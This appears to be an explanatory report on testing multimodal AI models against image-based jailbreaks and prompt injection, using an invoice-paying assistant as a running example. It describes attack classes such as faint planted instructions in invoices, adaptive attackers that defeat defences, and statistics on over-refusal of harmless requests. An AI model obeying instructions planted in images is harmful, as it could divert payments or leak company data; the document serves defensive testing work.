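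Even careful testers can change two things at once. When Chen, Dawoud and colleagues increased the number of tiles in a picture from one to 12, they also changed whether the harmful text was visible, because the pictures with the fewest tiles didn't show it. Attack success on one model rose by 46 percentage points, which at first seemed to show that more tiles worked better. When they kept the text visible and the grid fixed, and varied only how many different background images filled it, success stayed at about 46%.

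### Comparing matched results

Suppose testers try 200 goals once as text and once as an image, with these invented results:

| | Text succeeds | Text fails |
|---|---|---|
| Image succeeds | 40 | 30 |
| Image fails | 15 | 115 |

The image succeeds for 70 goals (35%) and the text for 55 (27.5%). The 155 goals with the same result in both forms give no information about which form works better. McNemar's test therefore uses only the other 45, which should split about evenly if the form makes no difference:

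$$\chi^2 = \frac{(30-15)^2}{30+15} = 5.0, \qquad p \approx 0.025$$

A split at least this uneven would happen by chance about one time in 40. If the testers had treated the results as two unrelated groups of 200, they would have got a $p$ of about 0.11 and probably dismissed the difference. Some goals are hard to achieve in any form, and pairing helps by removing that variation in difficulty.

A tester who compares 20 models this way should expect about one p-value below 0.05 by chance. Zhang, Feng and colleagues used a stricter threshold to allow for their 22 comparisons, and 16 of the 17 clear shifts still met it.

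Missing answers can also distort a paired test. In *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese*, Noe, Suzuki and colleagues (2026) could not get some of GPT-5's answers because a filter on Microsoft's Azure service rejected the requests. Testers should count these blocks as a separate outcome, because dropping the pairs may remove the most dangerous requests from the comparison.

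### Perception, compliance and harm

An attack can fail because the model did not read the picture, because it read the picture and refused, or because it complied but something else prevented the damage. The chance of harm is the product of three probabilities:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{perceives}) \times P(\text{complies} \mid \text{perceives}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{complies})$$

Suppose the invoice assistant can read a faint planted line on 20% of invoices and obeys half of the lines it reads. If an approval step lets 80% of the resulting payments through, the attack succeeds 8% of the time. If the next model reads the line on 95% of invoices and nothing else changes, the success rate rises to 38%.

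In *MSTS*, Röttger, Attanasio and colleagues (2025) gave ten models from 2024 400 prompts that were dangerous only when picture and text were combined. They called an answer "safe by accident" if it did no harm but showed no sign that the model had recognised the danger, for example because it asked what the user meant. Qwen2-VL and MiniCPM-2.6 each gave unsafe answers to 7.3% of the prompts, but 53% of Qwen2-VL's answers were safe by accident, compared with 9% of MiniCPM's. Excluding those answers, the unsafe share was 16% for Qwen2-VL and 8% for MiniCPM.

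But a model that misreads a picture can still give an unsafe answer. Noe and colleagues adapted these prompts into Japanese and scored image recognition separately from safety. Of the 38 answers in which the model had clearly misread the picture, 25 were harmless but useless, nine were unsafe, and four were safe and useful. In one of the useful answers, the model mistook a 10,000-yen note for a fictional 100,000-yen note but still warned that counterfeiting is a crime. Testers therefore can't tell from an answer's safety whether the model read the picture correctly, and have to measure that separately.

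The harmless code words used to find what a filter misses can also measure what a model perceives. In *多模態注入* (2026), a post on the Taiwanese technology site iThome, a developer who writes as Eric tested a Gemma 4 model this way with an event poster. The model repeated the poster's code in all 20 runs and never followed the planted instruction, whether it was typed, clearly printed on the poster or printed faintly. The repeated code showed that the picture had reached the model, but the code was near the top of the poster and the faint instruction was lower down, so the model may not have read the instruction. Each version had only five runs, and zero successes in five is compatible with a true rate of up to 45%.

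A better check would be to ask the model, in a separate conversation, to copy out the planted words. This gives a generous estimate of what the model perceives, because the request directs it to text it might otherwise overlook.

Software can check for a wrong payment, but someone has to judge whether an answer to a harmful request would really help. The grader that Chen, Dawoud and colleagues used scores a refusal as zero and any other answer on how specific and convincing it is.

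### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts, a 63% chance in 100, and a 98% chance in 392. The figure of 392 comes from a comparison that Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) criticise in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. Researchers had reported an 89% success rate for their own text jailbreak and 31% for an older one, but they chose the best of 392 answers for their own method and generated only one for the other.

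Chouldechova and colleagues also sent unmodified harmful requests to Llama 2, a much older model, 50 times each with its randomness set high. Of these requests, 83% got at least one answer that counted as harmful. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study scored 88% on the same model, though with a different grader. If an image attack gets 50 attempts, the text and control versions should get 50 too.

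Real attempts are rarely independent. The table applies the formula to Anthropic's results for Claude Fable 5.1, with its usual fallback to older models but without the injection filters:

| Setting | Successful attempts | Attempts per scenario | Scenarios broken, by the formula | Scenarios actually broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 9.26% | 200 | Almost 100% | 31 of 40 (78%) |
| Browser | 2.64% | 10 | 23% | 10 of 110 (9%) |
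| Computer use | 0.07% | 200 | 13% | 2 of 14 (14%) |

The formula is far too high for coding and browsing because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. If half of them break in 18% of attempts and the other half never do, the average is 9%, but no number of attempts will break more than half. The calculation should use a separate probability $p_i$ for each of the $N$ scenarios:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

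*Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) suggests collecting the necessary data by running each attack many times, always in a fresh conversation, and calculating a separate success rate for each attack. This doesn't cover an attacker who learns from each failure, whose later attempts are more likely to succeed than the first. It also doesn't cover a company that blocks a supplier after a few suspicious invoices, which makes later attempts less likely to succeed.

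### Attempts and scenarios

The computer-use result shows why testers should report success rates both per attempt and per scenario. Two of 2,800 attempts succeeded (0.07%), but they were in different scenarios, so attacks succeeded in 2 of 14 scenarios (14%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 43%). Treating all 2,800 attempts as separate situations would give a misleadingly narrow interval of 0.01% to 0.26%.

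The share of successful attempts measures how much work an attacker must do, while the share of broken scenarios measures how many situations a persistent attacker can exploit. The two measures can rank models differently. Claude Opus 5, with reasoning on, had five successful attempts, all in one scenario, while Fable 5.1 had fewer successful attempts but in two scenarios. Anthropic considers the difference in attempts too small to distinguish from noise, and the difference of one scenario is also too small.

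In the browser test, no attack succeeded in the 110 scenarios with Anthropic's strongest safeguards on. The upper 95% confidence limit on the attack success rate is still $1-0.05^{1/110}$, or about 2.7%. To bring it below 1%, Anthropic would need 299 scenarios without a successful attack.

### Attackers that adapt

A fixed set of attack images gives every model the same test, which helps developers notice when an update has brought back an old weakness. But it poorly predicts how a model will hold up against an attacker who can see an attempt fail and try something else.

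Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 defences against text jailbreaks and prompt injection. Their automated attackers repeatedly proposed attacks, scored the responses and revised the most promising candidates. These attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original studies had mostly reported rates near zero. For one defence, which trained the model on known attacks, the success rate was 2% on a fixed set of attacks, and an adaptive search raised the rate to 96%.

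An attack can also succeed more often when the attacker knows how the defence works. One defence, MELON, runs an agent a second time without the user's request and looks for tool calls that still appear. The search beat MELON 76% of the time without a description of the defence and 95% of the time with a full one. Testers should tell the attacker which safeguards are in place, since a real attacker may find out.

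On a selection of the tasks, human participants collectively succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. The human contest had more than 500 participants, so this compares a crowd with a single program. People may not have the same advantage with images. Nasr and colleagues note that simple algorithms that need little computing power defeated protections for image classifiers far more effectively than people could. An image test probably needs such algorithms for pixel changes, and people or language models for planted instructions.

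These results concern text, but the *Repeat-After-Me* experiments found the same pattern with images.

Anthropic points out that its adaptive tests deliberately favour the attacker by letting it practise on the test scenarios. Real attackers usually don't know the details of the system, and repeated attempts make them easier to detect. The success rate of an adaptive attack is therefore a poor predictor of how many doctored invoices will work. It is more useful for comparing defences, if the attacker makes the same effort against each. Testers should report how many queries the attacker made, what feedback it received and what it knew. They should also plot the success rate against the number of queries. If the curve is still rising when the test ends, the measured rate understates what an attacker with more queries could achieve.

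### Mistakes by graders

Testers usually rely on another model to judge whether an answer about a picture is harmful. Suppose this grader catches a share $T$ of the harmful answers and wrongly flags a share $F$ of the harmless ones. If the true harmful rate is $a$, the test will on average report

$$Ta + F(1-a).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues describe an example in which two models each give harmful responses exactly half the time and the grader is 80% accurate on both, but the measured rates of harmful responses are 60% and 46%. For the first model, the grader marks 90% of harmful responses ($T$) and 30% of harmless ones ($F$) as harmful. For the second, $T$ is 76% and $F$ is 16%.

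False alarms matter most when harmful answers are rare, as they were in the image tests by Röttger and colleagues. People judged about 180 of the 4,000 answers (4.5%) unsafe. GPT-4o, used as a grader, flagged 91% of these, but only 19% of its flags were correct, so its labels would have given an unsafe rate of about 22%. Gemini 1.5's labels would have given about 6%, which is close to the human figure, but partly because its false alarms offset the unsafe answers it missed.

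Noe and colleagues tested whether graders do better if they can see the picture, and if they also have a good answer written by a person for comparison. Each cell gives the share of unsafe answers that the grader caught, then the share of its flags that were correct:

| Grader | Comparison answer | With the picture | Without the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | No | 32% / 58% | 28% / 45% |
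| Gemini 3 Flash | Yes | 48% / 56% | 51% / 44% |
| GPT-4o | No | 34% / 45% | 24% / 37% |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 70% / 30% | 60% / 32% |

Without a comparison answer, both graders missed about two-thirds or more of the unsafe answers. Including the picture helped somewhat, but less consistently than the paper's summary suggests. When GPT-4o had a comparison answer, it did equally well on the paper's main overall score with and without the picture. The comparison answer helped GPT-4o catch more unsafe answers but also led it to flag safe refusals for being curt.

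Graders do better when the harm is plain from the text of the answer. In *Scenes as an Attack Surface* (2026), a grader and three people judged 50 answers to image jailbreaks without seeing the images. The grader counted 72% as successful attacks and the human majority counted 78%. They agreed on 94% of the answers, so the three disagreements must all have been attacks that the human majority counted as successful and the grader did not.

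People also disagree with one another. *MUSE* (2026), a platform for testing models with several kinds of input, reports agreement of 0.61 between the grader and people, and 0.56 between two people, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Chen, Dawoud and colleagues found that changing the grader typically moved success rates by about 10 percentage points, and by up to 18. Their clearest finding about a single property of the picture was a difference of 12 points, so they are right to limit their conclusions to the grader they used. Text tests have the same problem. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a set of text jailbreaks, two newer graders differed by about 30% on the same models.

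The remedy is to have people label a sample of answers, with separate error rates for each model and each form of the attack. *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a suitable sample of 2,869 answers, which covers plain text, random images and attack images and includes harmless requests. Testers can then correct the reported rate $r$:

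$$a = \frac{r-F}{T-F}$$

For the first model in the earlier example, this gives (0.60 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30), or 50%, the true rate. The correction fails if an attack also fools the grader, so Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand. A grader that sees the attack picture may need extra checks, because an instruction planted in the picture could influence it too.

### Refusals of harmless pictures

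A model that refuses every request with an image would pass any test made up only of attacks. Zhang, Feng and colleagues avoided this problem by using 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless ones that sound risky. Attaching a blank image raised Qwen3-VL-2B's refusal rate from 90.1% to 96.8% on the harmful requests, but also from 40.0% to 74.1% on the harmless ones.

They used signal detection theory to separate a general reluctance to answer from an ability to tell the two kinds of request apart. If $H$ and $F$ are now the shares of harmful and harmless requests that the model refuses, its ability to separate them is

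$$d' = z(H) - z(F),$$

where $z$ converts each share into a position on the normal curve. For Qwen3-VL-2B, $d'$ fell from about 1.54 to 1.21. The blank image made the model more reluctant and slightly worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. In all 14 settings where refusals of both kinds clearly changed, they moved in the same direction.

Counting refusals also misses answers that are safe but useless. Noe and colleagues reported both the share of answers that violated safety rules and the share that were good enough to use. On one set of 37 requests, the Japanese model LLM-JP-4-VL had a violation rate below 6%, but none of its answers were usable, largely because it tended to reply with little more than "no". When the researchers replaced the original photographs with Japanese equivalents, another model's share of usable answers fell from 40% to 5%. The violation rate of that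 model, InternVL3, hardly changed, so measuring violations alone would have missed the decline.

Even a low rate of false alarms on harmless images can matter a lot in use. Suppose one invoice in 10,000 contains an attack, and a filter blocks 95% of attacks and 1% of ordinary invoices. Out of a million invoices, it would block 95 attacks and 9,999 ordinary invoices, and workers might soon start approving blocked invoices without reading them. To show with 95% confidence that the filter blocks fewer than one ordinary invoice in 1,000, a company would need to run about 3,000 ordinary invoices through it without a false alarm.

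## What a systematic testing regime would cover

A company that can measure an attack properly still has to decide which attacks to run, on which images, and when to rerun them. This section takes most of its steps from OWASP's general guidance on AI security testing and the details from research on images. The combination is not an established standard, and the numbers for the invoice assistant are an example, not a recommended minimum.

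### Listing the channels

The first step in HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* (2026), a testing guide from a security-training company, is to list everything that reaches the model. An attacker could plant instructions in anything on that list that outsiders can write to. For images, the invoice assistant could have six channels:

| Channel | Example | Who controls the picture | Worst likely result | Attack to test first |
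|---|---|---|---|---|
| User upload | Worker uploads a photographed invoice | Supplier or worker | Payment to the wrong account | Planted instruction |
| Document | Assistant opens a PDF attached to an email | Supplier | The same payment, with nobody looking | Mismatch between the page and its text layer |
| Web page | Assistant checks a supplier's website | Site owner or advertiser | Company data sent to an outsider | Instruction split between picture and text |
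| Screenshot | Assistant operates the accounting software | Anyone whose text appears on the screen | Changed bank details in a supplier's record | Planted instruction on the screen |
| Camera | Worker points a phone at a delivery note | Whoever printed the note | Approval of goods that never arrived | Printed instruction, photographed |
| Tool result | Search tool returns scans of old invoices | Anyone who can add files to the archive | Payment based on a false record | Planted instruction stored weeks earlier |

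A picture needs more testing if an outsider controls it, nobody looks at it and the assistant can act on it. HackerDNA reports that OWASP recommends a quick check that software developer Simon Willison devised and named the "lethal trifecta". An agent is in danger if it can access private data, read untrusted content and communicate externally. The check is useful for data leaks, but it would miss the main risk here. An assistant with no private data could still read a doctored invoice and pay the wrong account.

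HackerDNA also advises testers to check the account that each tool uses. If the assistant only needs to look up suppliers but logs in with an account that can also edit their bank details, that is a fault testers can find without making any images.

OWASP recommends testing tool permissions without the model, by sending made-up tool calls directly to the software that checks them. For the invoice assistant, a tester would ask the payment service to pay an account that is not on file. If the payment goes through, the company is relying on the model alone to keep a doctored invoice from being paid. A rule in the system prompt does not count as an enforced control, because an injection can override it. Before trying an attack, testers should also confirm that each control works on ordinary invoices. Otherwise they can't tell whether the attack defeated the control or the control never worked.

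### Choosing the cases

The test plan for the invoice assistant varies five factors:

| Factor | Levels | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Channel | The six channels in the first table | 6 |
| Attack class | Preprocessing mismatch, perturbation, harmful request, planted instruction, instruction split between picture and text | 5 |
| Image variation | Clear digital file, small or faint text, recompressed file, printed and photographed page | 4 |
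| Outcome | Harmful or false answer, leaked data, unauthorised action | 3 |
| Language | English, another language in the Latin alphabet, a language in another script | 3 |

Testing would vary the language of requests because Derner and Batistič found a weakness that appeared only when requests were both in a picture and in a less widely used language. It would also vary text size, which affects some models much more than others. When Chen and colleagues shrank their planted line to 8 pixels, the attack's success rate fell from 47% to 7% on Claude Opus 4.7 and from 47% to 5% on GPT-5.5, but only from 85% to 76% on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

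One level from each factor makes a configuration, such as a planted instruction in small Czech print, in a PDF, that tries to trigger a payment. The number of possible configurations is

$$6 \times 5 \times 4 \times 3 \times 3 = 1{,}080.$$

With 20 cases per configuration, the company would need 21,600 cases. Pairwise coverage, a common shortcut in software testing, includes every pair of levels at least once instead of every full combination. Pairing each of the six channels with each of the five attack classes takes at least 30 configurations, and a careful arrangement fits all the other pairs into the same 30. That makes 600 cases, or about 3% of the full set.

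The 20 cases in a configuration should be 20 different invoices, since repeating one invoice 20 times would test only that invoice. Before generating the plan, testers should exclude any configurations that make no sense for the product, because deleting them afterwards can also remove the only test of a sensible pair.

The list of attack classes will also grow. According to NVIDIA's *Securing Agentic AI*, pictures without words can carry instructions too, and text recognition would find nothing to extract. Adding these pictures as a sixth class would raise the minimum to 36 configurations.

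Testers should run each case twice, once on the model alone and once on the finished product, which doubles the total to 1,200 runs. OWASP advises sending attacks through the same route as production traffic, with the same filters, prompts and permissions, because that is what an attacker faces. Testing the model alone shows how much the company depends on its filters. If attacks succeed on 60% of invoices without the filter and on none with it, one mistake in the filter could expose the company to most of those attacks.

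### What pairwise coverage misses

Testing factors in pairs finds weaknesses that depend on a combination of two factors, and these are common enough to matter. On Claude Opus 4.7, Chen and colleagues' attack worked 18% of the time with the text in the centre of the page and 1% with it on the left. On GPT-5.5, it worked 0% of the time in the centre and 14% on the left. The attack worked most often on both models with the text at the top of the page. Testing only the centre would have found no weakness on GPT-5.5, and testing only the left would have found almost none on Claude Opus 4.7.

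A weakness can also depend on three factors. Suppose the software that converts PDFs makes small print too blurred for the filter to read but leaves it just legible to the model. A planted instruction then gets through only if it is in small print and in a PDF. The plan tests planted instructions in PDFs in only one configuration, with one of the four image variations, so it has a one-in-four chance of including small print.

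The five factors allow 699 combinations of three levels. Each configuration contains 10 of these, so 30 configurations can include at most 300, or 43%. Covering all of them would take at least 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 configurations and 2,400 cases. The team can run fewer cases by keeping the 30 configurations and adding by hand any combination it has reason to worry about, such as small print in PDFs.

Even a pair that the plan includes gets only a brief test. An attack that succeeds 5% of the time has a 36% chance ($0.95^{20}$) of failing in all 20 tests. If an attack does succeed, testers won't know which of the configuration's five levels caused it until they retest, changing one level at a time.

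### Adaptive attacks and severity

The 600 cases use fixed images, which badly underestimate an attacker who learns from each failure. Chen and colleagues allowed their adaptive attacker up to 1,600 queries per task. One such attack on each of the 30 configurations would therefore take up to

$$30 \times 1{,}600 = 48{,}000$$

queries, or 80 times as many as sending each of the 600 fixed cases once.

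The real number would probably be lower, because the attack stops when it succeeds. On GPT-5.5, the 47% of attacks that succeeded took 13.1 rounds on average, with up to 32 queries in each round, and the rest used all 50 rounds. The average attack therefore took about

$$32 \times (0.47 \times 13.1 + 0.53 \times 50) \approx 1{,}045$$

queries. At that rate, 30 attacks would need about 31,000. The same calculation gives about 35,000 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 15,000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A model that is harder to attack costs more to test.

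Spreading these attacks evenly across all possible failures would waste many of them on minor ones. OWASP suggests ranking an agent's failures by how much the agent can do without a person involved, whether the effect lasts into later sessions or spreads to other agents, and whether anyone can undo it. By these criteria, changing a supplier's saved bank details is worse than making one wrong payment, because every later payment to that supplier would also go to the attacker.

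Suppose ten of the 30 configurations aim at an unauthorised action, ten at a data leak and ten at a bad answer. The company could run two adaptive attacks on each unauthorised-action configuration and one on each data-leak configuration, and test the bad-answer configurations with fixed images only. The limit is still 48,000 queries, but 32,000 of them now go to unauthorised actions, which could do the most harm.

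Success rates alone would be a poor guide to this budget. An attack that works 1% of the time and diverts €40,000 costs €400 per attempt on average, while one that works 30% of the time and wastes €50 of a worker's time costs €15. OWASP warns against dismissing a severe outcome just because it was rare in testing.

The length of each search should also depend on what the attacker stands to gain. For attacks that make a model misjudge its input, OWASP's rule is to keep searching as long as a realistic attacker could and would. Someone after a €40,000 payment might well go beyond 1,600 queries.

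In OWASP's order of work for computed pixel changes, testers start with a white-box attack if an attacker could get the model's weights, then attack through the model's outputs, then try transferring an attack from another model, and finally make changes by hand. They may skip the remaining methods once they find an unacceptable failure. This saves money, but they need to try the skipped methods after a fix, because the fix may block only the method that worked.

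### Running the tests and fixing failures

OWASP recommends pairing each attack with an automatic check for the result it aims to produce, such as a payment call containing the attacker's account number. To make a run repeatable, testers should keep the same records a company would keep when investigating a wrong payment. Eric's iThome post also recommends recording the exact request sent to the model and a hash of the source file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. With these records, a tester can tell whether two different results came from the same picture.

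Testing would also cover the people in the system. OWASP lists approval fatigue, in which workers approve requests without reading them, as something to test. An approval step may work when a tester is watching one payment but fail when the worker is busy, so the company could put one doctored invoice among 50 ordinary ones and see whether the worker who approves payments notices it.

When an attack succeeds, the best fix is often outside the model. HackerDNA quotes the leaders of OWASP's project: "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." They advise building the surrounding system so that a fooled model cannot do serious damage. The payment service could refuse any account not already on file and require a phone call to the supplier before anyone adds a new one. This would stop the wrong payment whether the cause was a planted instruction, a misread digit or an ordinary forgery.

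Defenses that only alter the image are less reliable. In tests by Chen and colleagues, heavy JPEG compression cut the attack's success rate from 47% to 21% on GPT-5.5, from 47% to 24% on Claude Opus 4.7 and from 85% to 65% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The attacker had not tried to adapt to the compression.

After a repair, testers should resend the original attack, run a new adaptive search with the repair in place, and check that ordinary invoices still go through. They should then publish the results by channel and attack class, with the number of cases in each, so that customers can see whether a channel such as the camera went untested, which they could not learn from a single score of 99%. OWASP treats gaps in coverage as findings and asks testers to report the threats they did not test.

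### What should trigger a rerun

OWASP recommends testing at least before deployment and at regular intervals afterwards. Certain changes should also trigger a new test immediately:

| Change | What may go wrong | What to run again |
|---|---|---|
| New model | It reads fainter text, or an old defence stops working | The whole plan, including adaptive attacks |
| New image encoder | Perturbations from a different public model start to work | Perturbations, and small or faint text |
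| New resizing rule | Hidden text appears, or blurred text becomes legible | Preprocessing tests and small print |
| New filter | It misses some languages or blocks ordinary invoices | All attacks with safeguards on, plus ordinary invoices |
| New tool permission | An old attack can do more damage | Direct tool calls and all unauthorised actions |

How well a defence works can depend heavily on the model. Chen and colleagues tested several defences, including a system-prompt rule against using any tool unless the user had explicitly asked for it. The rule cut the attack's success rate from 47% to 8% on Claude Opus 4.7 and from 85% to 18% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only from 47% to 46% on GPT-5.5. A company that relied on this rule and switched from Claude to GPT-5.5 would have lost nearly all the protection it provided, even with the same prompt.

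Resizing can matter just as much. Halving an image's resolution and then enlarging it again stopped most of the attacks on GPT-5.5. If a company's software happens to blur images this way, upgrading to sharper images could make its system much easier to attack.

The company may not know that a provider has changed an encoder or a resizing rule. It can watch for such changes by sending the same few dozen harmless images every day, each containing code words in different sizes and contrasts, and counting how many of the words the model can read. If the count suddenly rises or falls, the company has reason to run the larger tests.

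Giving the assistant a new permission requires less testing than giving it a new model. If the assistant gains permission to edit supplier records, its ability to read images hasn't changed, so the company can skip most of the tests for false answers.

### Dividing the work

No single team can run the whole plan. The model developer has the weights, so it should run the white-box attacks and test the encoder. It should also test, in many languages, whether the model refuses requests presented as images, because otherwise every customer would have to repeat the same tests. Customers need separate results for images and text, and notice of any change to the encoder or to how images are resized.

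The company that builds the assistant should test everything specific to its product, including upload handling, filters, connected tools and the approval step. It should also be responsible for testing the full path from uploaded invoice to completed payment, since only it controls both ends. A good result from the model's developer covers only one part of that path. OWASP advises sending test documents through the real intake process for the same reason. Pasting the planted text straight into a prompt does not test the software that normally extracts it.

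An outside tester is most useful for adaptive attacks and for checking the other two parties' claims. The tester should keep some test cases secret from the builder, who might otherwise tune the filters to them. OWASP notes that the work takes people who understand AI models and people who know how to attack software, and a small company is unlikely to employ both.

Outside testers also need enough access to run each test. Respan (2026), a company that sells AI testing, recommends sorting tests by the access they require, because someone who can only converse with an agent can't examine how its developers built it. If the tester can't see the resized image, for example, the report should list the resizing test as not done rather than passed.

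The parties should agree on terms in writing before testing starts. HackerDNA advises getting explicit permission, setting a spending limit, and planting attacks only in content that the tester controls. A doctored invoice in a shared archive could affect a colleague who never agreed to take part.

### What existing frameworks ask for

OWASP published a new edition of its ten main risks for language-model applications in August 2026, with prompt injection still in first place. Respan reports that the new entry on prompt injection includes instructions hidden in images. The list gives companies a clear reason to test images, but OWASP (2026) calls it guidance, so it doesn't oblige them to. Respan points out that auditors and large customers treat OWASP's documents as a baseline, so a supplier's contract may still require it to follow them.

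According to Respan, an expert vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and a record of 6,639 classified incidents for the rest. By incidents alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten. The project's leaders think this is because companies work hard to prevent it, but it may also be because companies fail to recognise some attacks.

OWASP's testing guidance is more demanding than its list. In the section on agents, OWASP tells testers to try prompt injection on every external input, including uploaded files and tool results, so a company that accepts images would have to test them to follow this advice. But the guidance is also voluntary, and a company could easily apply it to text alone. None of the 32 tests in OWASP's *AI Testing Guide* has images in its title, although the tests for indirect prompt injection and evasion attacks could include them.

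NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), helps a tester write a threat model. According to an OECD summary, it classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, access and knowledge, and pairs each class with defences and their limits. NIST describes it as "voluntary guidance", so it supports image tests without requiring them. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems, also imposes no requirements. OWASP links its list to both, which lets a tester describe a finding in terms that other companies will recognise.

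The framework that asks for image tests most directly is from Pillar Security, which sells AI security products and so has an interest in more testing. Its *Insufficient Multimodal Security Testing* treats the absence of such tests as a separate risk and recommends testing for injection and abusive content "in all formats", which a text-only programme would not satisfy.

Pillar Security links this risk to Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk systems, a category that probably doesn't include an ordinary invoice assistant. Lempinen and colleagues write more broadly that the Act makes adversarial testing a necessity for AI systems. But a general legal duty to do adversarial testing leaves room for argument about how much of it must involve images. A company that hires an auditor should list the six channels in the contract, because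 an auditor asked only to test "the model" could reasonably test it with text alone.

### Cost, old test sets and disclosure

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method is expensive, since each task uses attacker and judge models as well as the target. If each query needs one call to each of the three models, at an average of two cents a call, the 48,000 queries would cost 48,000 × 3 × $0.02 = $2,880. Actual prices vary, and skilled staff would cost far more. But the query cost is small for a company that lets software make payments, and one diverted invoice could easily exceed it.

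The full plan would be excessive for an assistant that only describes photographs. Chen and colleagues suggest lighter settings for teams with less money. Lempinen and colleagues' AVISE framework lets users choose how often to repeat each test based on its risk and cost. A small company could run the 600 fixed cases and use adaptive attacks only on the two or three configurations that could lead to a payment.

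Test sets also go out of date, because attackers find new methods and developers may train on the old ones. Lempinen and colleagues criticise garak, a widely used scanner for language models, for relying heavily on fixed sets of attacks. The company can keep one set unchanged, to catch old weaknesses that return after an update, and replace part of a second set every few months. OWASP also suggests keeping attacks whose risk a company has accepted. An attack that only produces a rude reply today may matter a great deal once the assistant can email suppliers.

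Labels can also go out of date. Respan notes that the code LLM06 meant excessive agency (giving a model more power than it needs) in the previous OWASP list and means uncontrolled resource use in the new one, so reports should give the list's year along with the code.

Disclosure is a harder problem, because a good test set is also a collection of working attacks. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, reusing previously successful wordings more than doubled the attack's success rate on Gemini 3.1 Pro but made little or no difference on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Publishing such wordings would have helped attackers a lot against Gemini, the weakest of the three models, but very little against the other two.

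Keeping tests secret also has drawbacks, because customers can't check a score if they know nothing about the test, and other developers can't fix a weakness they haven't heard of. OWASP advises testers to assume that attackers already know the attacks in their test sets, so a company should never rely on secrecy as a defence.

A reasonable compromise is to publish the attack classes, the number of cases, the success rates and the untested combinations, but keep the images private. Eric did something similar on a small scale when he kept the raw records of the poster experiment and published a summary that a person had checked. An outside tester can examine the full set under a confidentiality agreement and confirm that the summary is accurate. The company should also send working attacks to the developers of the affected models, and can release old images once those developers have fixed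 the problem.

Some weaknesses, such as prompt injection, have no complete fix. For those, the company might publish a few examples that no longer work on current models, so that other testers can see how difficult the test was, and keep the rest for its next rerun.
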